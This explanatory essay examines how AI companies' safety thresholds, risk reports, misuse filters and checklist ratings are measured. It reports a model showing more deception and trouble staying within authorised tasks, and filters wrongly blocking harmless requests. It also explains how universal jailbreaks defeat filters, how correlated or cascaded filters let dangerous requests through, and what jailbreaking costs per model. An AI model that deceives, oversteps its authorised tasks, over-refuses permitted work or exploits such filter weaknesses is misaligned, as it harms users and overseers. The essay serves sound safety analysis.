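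Anthropic already depended less on this verdict because, when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Meeting a requirement without first settling whether it applies is a good way to handle an ambiguous case when doing so takes little effort.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped AI R&D-4. Its definition of dangerous progress in AI research has changed repeatedly:

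| Policy | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Replaces both with compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specifies progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
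| July 2026 | Excludes cases where overall progress is constant or slowing |

Verdicts from different years can't be read as a series, because a "no" today means something quite different from the "no" for Opus 4.6, which meant that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, a company has an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

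Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible". Staff assessing a model would have known that finding it had crossed a threshold could halt much of the company's work.

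This incentive can distort a verdict even if nobody lies. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and five defensible methods put the pace at 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 times normal. A company that wants to avoid a "yes" can find good reasons to prefer the first two methods, and one that wants a "yes" can find good reasons to prefer the others. If all five methods gave 1.2, the choice of method wouldn't change the verdict. The incentive therefore does the most harm in the zone of ambiguity, which is where the thresholds turned out to be.

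A company could measure more precisely whether a model has crossed a threshold, let outsiders decide, or reduce what it must do if the answer is yes. Anthropic mainly did the last. Its new policy separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the AI-research threshold, the industry recommendation includes making a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with the models. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, regular tests of its models' behaviour, better internal searches for ways around its filters, and published reports with outside review.

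An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Deciding whether that evidence is clear is a second judgment open to the same pressure. A company rarely knows what its rivals are training, so it could easily conclude that the evidence of its lead wasn't clear.

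### What "double the rate of progress" means

The current AI-research threshold is more precise than earlier ones, but working out how high it is takes some arithmetic. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress.

Doubling means as much progress in one year as two normal years would bring. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency from better algorithms, which together make a ninefold gain. Two such years bring a gain of

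9 × 9 = 81

so a company would need an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling 9 to 18 would be a mistake, because an 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 years' worth of normal progress.

Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold gain, which is three normal years' worth in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the pace of discovery depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments:

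pace = √(work × computing power)

To triple the pace with the same computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. These numbers are rough, but the clarification of April 2026 made a large difference, because a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold on one reading and been far below it on the other.

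It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the answer under the July 2026 wording would still be "no".

### How far the Risk Reports quantify risk

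The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and has said "quantify risk". They cover important internal models as well as released ones, and in them Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its overall ratings in words. It makes eight main claims about the danger from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

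Readers can't combine such words with any precision. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%, the chance that this misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is anywhere from

0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%

to

0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%

which is an eighteenfold range. The report raised Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This is a graded scale, and it recorded a change that a verdict of "acceptable" would have hidden. But nobody outside can tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

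For AI research, the public version gave the acceleration only as "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.1.

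METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

The reports disclose problems better than they measure risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic revealed in August. An outsider with a checklist would probably have recorded the filters as present the whole time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the gap also led Anthropic to raise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

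Outside review helps, within limits that Anthropic largely sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a deeper study two weeks later, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers. The policy requires an outside review if a model is above the AI-research threshold and significant passages are removed from its report, though Anthropic has arranged some reviews before it had to. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has also been able to request a review of any report,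 but that review may be private.

### The "yes" of November 2026

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's October study put progress at Anthropic at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz adds that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In the ninefold example, that interval means a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The cut-off of 2 is almost exactly in the middle of the interval from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence supports saying the threshold has been crossed about as well as saying it hasn't.

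People who studied the evidence therefore disagreed. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unpublished evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's system card of 9 November said the company did not think Mythos 5.2 had met it, but was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's conclusion because it came days after an estimate of roughly double speed.

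The next day, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the declaration appeared in a document for investors ahead of the company's sale of shares, and was based on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. The policy allows a verdict based on expectation, which is reasonable because progress is measured after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted in the same document that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

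A forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

This episode is some evidence for Karnofsky's view of incentives. Anthropic declared a "yes" nine months after making that answer less burdensome, while the evidence was still ambiguous. But the pace of research had also risen, and a company selling shares has other incentives to say yes. It can face lawsuits for leaving out a serious risk, and rapid progress may attract investors. We can't separate these causes from a single case.

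### The dispute over firm thresholds

The best argument for firm thresholds is that they make companies prepare. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirements led it to develop better filters, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Such work involves many teams with other priorities, who can postpone a general aim to reduce risk more easily than a fixed requirement that gives them a common deadline.

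Firm thresholds also let outsiders hold a company to its commitments, and a cut-off set in advance is harder to explain away once a model gets close to it. In the example of the five methods, a company that had named its method beforehand could not have later chosen the answer that suited it.

Karnofsky accepts much of this but thinks promises motivate people only if they are both ambitious and achievable. The old policy required whatever would make the risk low, whether or not one company could do it. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. He also argues that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and that in the current political climate the company would look alarmist. He would rather it publish its risks and set goals it can reach.

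The new goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The company had aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. The system was also part of its plan for the AI-research threshold, so it had done some of that work before declaring the "yes". However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

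Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some say that its employees had repeatedly assured them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They expected Anthropic to change individual safeguards but keep its promise to pause. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

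The critics have the stronger argument about what the old policy appeared to promise. Anthropic had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the promise was never that firm, because the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and it did. A company that writes its own thresholds can always move them, so firm wording protects the public only to the extent that the company would be embarrassed to break it.

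Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They think honesty about real constraints is better than promises the company won't keep, and they value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They think the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

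### Release remains a yes-or-no decision

A company must eventually release a model or hold it back, however detailed the evidence. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

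Both problems are matters of degree. If developers record both their decision and how often each problem occurs, they can see how much a later model has improved and whether they are holding it to the same standard. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A company can make the choice less all-or-nothing by deciding separately for different users. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available directly only to people and organisations the company has vetted.

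On 30 November, Anthropic made a broader decision to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under its old policy. The new policy contains no general promise to pause, but since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may do so whenever it considers this appropriate.

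## Measuring how well a safeguard works

Suppose two AI products each have a misuse filter, but one filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and the other misses 30%. Both products would satisfy a policy that requires "a misuse filter."

Five quantities can differ behind the same "yes":

- the miss rate, or share of dangerous requests that the safeguard lets through
- the false-alarm rate, or share of harmless requests that it blocks
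- coverage, or the share of users and products it applies to
- the effort an attacker needs to defeat it
- the time the developer takes to repair it after a failure

### Misses and false alarms

A filter typically scores each request and blocks those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and borderline requests as a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1, though that model's filters still block requests more often than Claude Opus 5's do.

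A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything misses nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, reports how often Claude models refused to work on toxin sequences and on harmless ones. Opus 4.8 was much better than Sonnet 5 at telling the two apart. It refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Judged on toxin refusals alone, Sonnet 5 would look slightly safer.

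False-alarm rates have to be very low because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter catches 99% of those. In a million requests, it stops 99 dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it also blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, so 97% of its blocks are mistakes. With a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, and 83% of its blocks are still mistakes.

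Those two rates are close to what Anthropic has achieved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the company's earlier filter refused 0.38% of real traffic and a newer one flagged 0.05%.

An average can also hide which users get the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier filter, reports false-alarm rates of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. Most users would rarely notice such a filter, but a research chemist might run into it every day.

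### A miss rate depends on the test

The same model can have very different miss rates on different sets of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes three tests of how two models handle dangerous biology requests:

| Share of requests handled safely | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe requests, model without filters | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Severe requests written to get around refusals, model without filters | 10.3% | 98.2% |
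| SecureBio's requests, model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks safe in the first test and almost defenceless in the second. OpenAI cautions that the second set was meant to defeat its older models, so the result is much more informative about determined attackers than about ordinary use. Half of the requests in Astra's test came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes its 98.2% more convincing.

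SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the third test. The test counts any substantive answer to a request on its list as a miss, though some of those answers are more dangerous than others. It also included harmless requests. Astra wrongly blocked 4.7% of these, up from 1%, while its misses fell by about half.

### Gaps in coverage

If a filter checks a share c of dangerous requests and misses a share m of those it checks, the share that gets through is

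1 − c(1 − m)

If a filter checks only 70% of dangerous requests and misses 1% of those, 30.7% of all dangerous requests get through. That is slightly worse than the filter in the opening example that checks every request but misses 30% of the dangerous ones. The real share could be higher, since attackers can look for the product without the filter.

Coverage gaps can have ordinary technical causes. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs that it is acting outside a user's instructions, but not in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for developers. The company says this is because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, the system monitors some requests but can't pause the conversation automatically.

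Developers also relax safeguards for people they have vetted. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw under its standard safeguards, and 92% under the settings for approved security staff. A single figure for Astra would be wrong for one group or the other. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that companies report separately on each major way they offer a model.

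### Two filters that each miss 10%

Companies often use several safeguards together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose either of two filters can block a request, and each misses 10% of dangerous ones. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If both fail on the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and 10% gets through. A checklist records two safeguards in both cases.

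Most pairs of filters probably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives detection rates for its monitoring system on prompts, on the model's answers and overall. Turning these into miss rates allows a rough check of independence:

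| | Missed on prompts | Missed on answers | Expected overall if independent | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

If all three figures describe the same cases, the system missed about four times as many as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers reduced the miss rate only from 20.2% to 19.4%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so miss rates in everyday use are probably lower, but lower miss rates wouldn't make the two checks more independent.

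OpenAI keeps its models' refusal training for biological requests separate from its filters, so that the two are less likely to fail together. This is sensible, but two systems trained separately can still fail on the same requests. Running both on the same dangerous requests and counting how many get past both would measure this directly.

The arrangement of the filters matters too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second filter. OpenAI uses a similar design. A cascade blocks a request only if both filters flag it, so the second can't catch a dangerous request that the first missed. The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

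| Arrangement | Misses if independent | Misses if both fail on the same requests | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Both must flag | 19% | 10% | 0.04% |

Two independent filters can therefore miss anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on how the company connects them. In practice, developers make the first filter of a cascade very sensitive, since a flag leads only to a second check. If the first filter misses 1% and the second 10%, the cascade misses about 11%. Anthropic's final design, a cascade that also reuses calculations from inside the model, cost less than a fortieth as much to run as a single large filter.

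### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

A dangerous project usually needs many answers, so getting one past a filter may not help an attacker much. Suppose someone needs ten answers and the filter misses 30% of requests at random. The chance of getting every answer on the first try is about 6 in a million. Retrying would work eventually, but it would take about 33 requests, and the 23 blocked ones would give the developer plenty of chances to notice and ban the account. OpenAI relies on this kind of friction in its biological safeguards.

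The calculation fails if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for many different requests. The attacker may then get all ten answers at once. Testers therefore measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A yes-or-no record of whether safeguards can be defeated would therefore be the same for all of them. But the time an expert needed to defeat the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, between two leading systems released six months apart.

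That comparison covers biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on such tests, describes a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to defeat for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other kinds. AISI also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so a buyer can't assume a more capable model is better protected.

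*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American non-profit FAR.AI, measures a safeguard's strength by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated this cost for each.

| Model | Estimated cost |
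|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

All four models have safeguards, but the strongest would cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as the weakest. For cyberattacks alone, defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards cost only $24.

These costs are for an attacker who does little beyond running the tools. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. They could see how the filters classified each request, which a real attacker could not, and OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would probably stop a casual attacker, but we can't tell from FAR.AI's figure how long they would hold up against specialists.

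### Counting weaknesses

Cunningham and colleagues counted the serious weaknesses people found in successive versions of Anthropic's filters. They called a weakness serious if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Test requests | Serious weaknesses | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
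| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second system appears to have less than half as many weaknesses as the first, but the counts are small. If the two were equally strong, there would still be about a one in four chance that the second had two or fewer of their combined 15 weaknesses. The time needed to find the most complete attacks also suggests that the second system was stronger, though it had only one such attack. That attack took 100 hours to find, while the four on the first system took an average of 27.

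No participant in the paid testing programme found an attack on the cascade that produced nearly fully detailed answers to all eight questions. This result was a false negative, because experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is one per 570 hours of similar effort. Fifteen people working full time would put in that many hours in a week. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

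### How long a weakness stays open

An attack that took 100 hours to find may take minutes to reuse, so the developer's speed of repair also matters. If attackers need t days to find a new universal jailbreak and the developer needs r days to notice and repair it, the safeguard is open for a share of the time equal to

r / (r + t)

If a safeguard takes 20 days to defeat (t) and 5 days to repair (r), it is broken 20% of the time. Making it take twice as long to defeat reduces that share to 11%, but repairing it within one day instead reduces it to 5%.

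OpenAI reports repairing its safeguards against the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking turned off, the jailbreak let the model complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model completed 10% with the safeguards then in place and 0% after further changes. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

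Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't fix weak safeguards in copies it doesn't control. Users can also remove the filters and cheaply train away the model's refusals. For such a model, a "yes" for safeguards on release day may be almost useless as a guide to the copies in use a month later.

### RAND's security levels

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on the attacker it has to stop. A cost of $14,000 might stop a teenager but not a criminal gang. AISI advises developers to state their requirements before testing.

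*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), sets out five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights from theft, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
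| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

This graded scale is more useful than a record that a company "protects its weights", because it lets a government worried about foreign spies see that SL3 isn't enough.

A company's security level depends on the attack it is least able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, says the researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack. A company that defended against 37 of them would score 97% on a checklist, but an amateur could still steal its weights using the last one. Even if the company had a defence against all 38, and each independently had a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them would hold is only 68%.

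A system's security level can also fall even if the system hasn't changed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more capable. Defences that stop today's cybercrime groups may not stop the same groups once they have better AI models, so a rating needs to include the date it was made.

The top level of the scale is the hardest to verify, because no company can hire a state agency to mount a top-priority attack as a test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation and proposes a standard for reaching it. Auditors could check that the required defences exist, but they would be relying on the standard for the claim that those defences are enough.

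The levels also cover only theft of the weights, so a company at SL5 could still have a filter that misses 30% of dangerous requests. They don't cover research ideas, which a person can give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for such ideas, with 44 kinds of attack. RAND calls that scale "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so a company still has to decide which level it needs.

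Outsiders rarely know which level a company has reached. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, notes that companies don't state their levels publicly and gives only the speaker's own estimate.

### The case for recording presence

It is much easier to audit whether a safeguard exists than how strong it is. An inspector can use a company's records and a few trial requests to confirm that a filter exists. Measuring the effort needed to defeat it takes skilled attackers, access to the system and agreement on what counts as a successful attack. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them across models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry list of safeguards by type, makes no claims about effectiveness for a similar reason.

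Recording only whether a safeguard exists also gives attackers almost no help. OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards and keeps details that attackers could use in an internal report. Even a single number can help attackers, who can tell from FAR.AI's cost figures which of four models is cheapest to attack. FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try others anyway. This argument is persuasive when costs range as widely as $58 to $14,000, because a few attempts would reveal the difference. Developers can also publish miss rates and hours of expert effort, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, while showing the weak points only to trusted testers.

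The best argument for a presence indicator is that a missing safeguard is informative. A product without a filter lets through everything that the model itself doesn't refuse, though a product with one could still have almost any miss rate. FAR.AI designed its minimum standard with this in mind. A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block, but meeting it doesn't certify that a model is secure.

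A capability test is more reliable when it finds a capability than when it doesn't, whereas a check for safeguards is usually more reliable when it finds none, unless the company has kept the safeguard secret.

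## Rating companies with yes-or-no checklists

Rating a whole company means combining many safeguards, policies and disclosures into one score. The simplest method is to count the "yes" answers on a list of yes-or-no items. Each item hides any differences above its cut-off, though a long enough list might make up for this.

### Two ratings that count "yes" answers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures how much AI developers tell the public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. They drew the items from recent research and the lessons of two earlier editions, and outside reviewers checked the list. Thirty-four items cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. One item is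 whether the company discloses how much computing power its final training run used.

Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and resolved disagreements by discussion, and each company could then respond. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

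*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a 30-item checklist to assess whether companies had kept eight commitments. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The wording of each item came from the commitments. A company got a "yes" only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. A "no" could therefore be a false absence, because a company might have done the work without publishing evidence.

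The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no items to break broad promises into parts that a scorer could decide on, with less left to the scorer's judgement. They also argue that scoring is simpler with only one distinction to make, a point they take from the transparency index's first edition. They concede that such items are "potentially reductive", but argue that many small items can add up to a more complex scale and that others can use the published evidence to score the companies differently.

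### When a sum measures degree

The reply is correct if the items are increasingly hard versions of the same test. Suppose X is the number of hours an expert needs to defeat a filter, and four items ask whether X is at least 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Using the presence indicator I for each cut-off cₖ, the total is

score = Σ I(X ≥ cₖ)

A score of 2 means that X is at least 10 but less than 100. The four items form a scale with five levels, and more cut-offs would make it finer. Psychologists call such a list a Guttman scale. Anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones, so the total shows exactly which items they passed.

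Four items in the transparency index work this way. They concern mitigations, the steps a company takes after a model's main training to reduce its risks.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which mitigations it uses | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| How well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 0 |

Eight companies list their mitigations, five of those eight also match them to risks, and three of those five also report how well the mitigations work. A company with two of these four points has therefore listed its mitigations and matched them to risks, but has not reported how well they work.

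Most checklists cover many different subjects, and their totals show only how many subjects reached the minimum. Suppose each item on a ten-item list is also graded from 0 for absent to 4 for thorough. Firm A barely meets all ten items and gets 1 on each, while firm B gets 4 on eight items and 0 on the other two. The table also shows two ways of extending the list to forty items.

| Scoring method | Firm A | Firm B |
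|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no items | 10 | 8 |
| The same ten items, graded from 0 to 4 | 10 | 32 |
| Forty yes-or-no items: four increasingly hard versions of each original item | 10 | 32 |
| Forty yes-or-no items: thirty new subjects, with both firms behaving as before | 40 | 32 |

Both longer lists consist of many small items, but only the one with harder versions shows that B does more thorough work. Adding new subjects increases A's lead. Whether Wang and colleagues' reply holds therefore depends on which items someone adds.

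Two of the items on their list together measure how far a company goes in sharing information. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one that clearly shared information about risks. The seven items on public reporting mostly cover separate subjects, such as a model's capabilities, its limitations and its effects on society.

The offer to let others rescore the companies is more convincing, because Wang and colleagues published their reasons and sources for all 480 scores. A new rater would still have to read those sources, since a score of 1 doesn't show how fully a company met an indicator.

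Graded totals can mislead too. If one of firm B's two missing items is protection of its model weights, a score of 32 out of 40 could hide a serious danger. A rating should list the items that scored zero alongside the total.

### What a lead of six points means

The companies' answers show how well a total ranks them. If two totals differ by D, and the companies got different results on M items, the lower scorer is ahead on

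(M − D) / 2

of those items. Wan and colleagues report how often each pair of companies got the same result, which gives M.

| Companies | Totals | Items with different results | Higher scorer ahead on | Lower scorer ahead on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 46 and 35 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Google and Amazon | 41 and 39 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Writer and AI21 Labs | 72 and 66 | 40 | 23 | 17 |

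Anthropic discloses nearly everything on this list that OpenAI discloses, plus 13 things that OpenAI doesn't, so almost anyone would call Anthropic more transparent. Writer also outscores AI21 Labs, but whether it is more transparent is much less clear. Writer got every point for disclosures about computing power, while AI21 Labs got 22%, so an energy analyst would probably find Writer more transparent. A copyright lawyer might prefer AI21 Labs, which got 92% of the points for disclosing how it acquired its data, compared with Writer's 58%.

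### Weights that come from counting

Adding up items weights each subject by its number of items, even if nobody chose those weights. In the White House study, the commitment on public reporting has seven items, so keeping it in full is worth 23% of the total score. The commitment on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses has two items and is worth 7%. If all eight commitments counted equally, each would be worth 12.5%.

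Some companies also got points for commitments that didn't apply to them. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, but the researchers still gave them points for labelling such content. Four items covered this labelling, so a company could get as many points from them as Apple got in total. Apple made such models and got none of the four points. A fairer method would record these items as "not applicable" and leave them out of the calculation. A company with 16 of 30 points, four of them for items that didn't apply, would then have 12 of 26, and its score would fall from 53% to 46%.

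A small step could also earn a full point. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that the commitments were too vague to justify a stricter standard.

### Why the transparency average fell by 17 points

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Companies seem to have become much more secretive, but the researchers also changed the test. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged.

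Some items became harder to satisfy. In 2024, a company could get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked on after the main training stage. A company that published the same description in both years could therefore go from "yes" to "no".

The set of companies also changed. The nine that the researchers scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, while the other four averaged about 22. The returning companies other than AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, lost only about 6 points on average. That average combines changes ranging from a 31-point gain for IBM to a 37-point loss for Mistral. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't.

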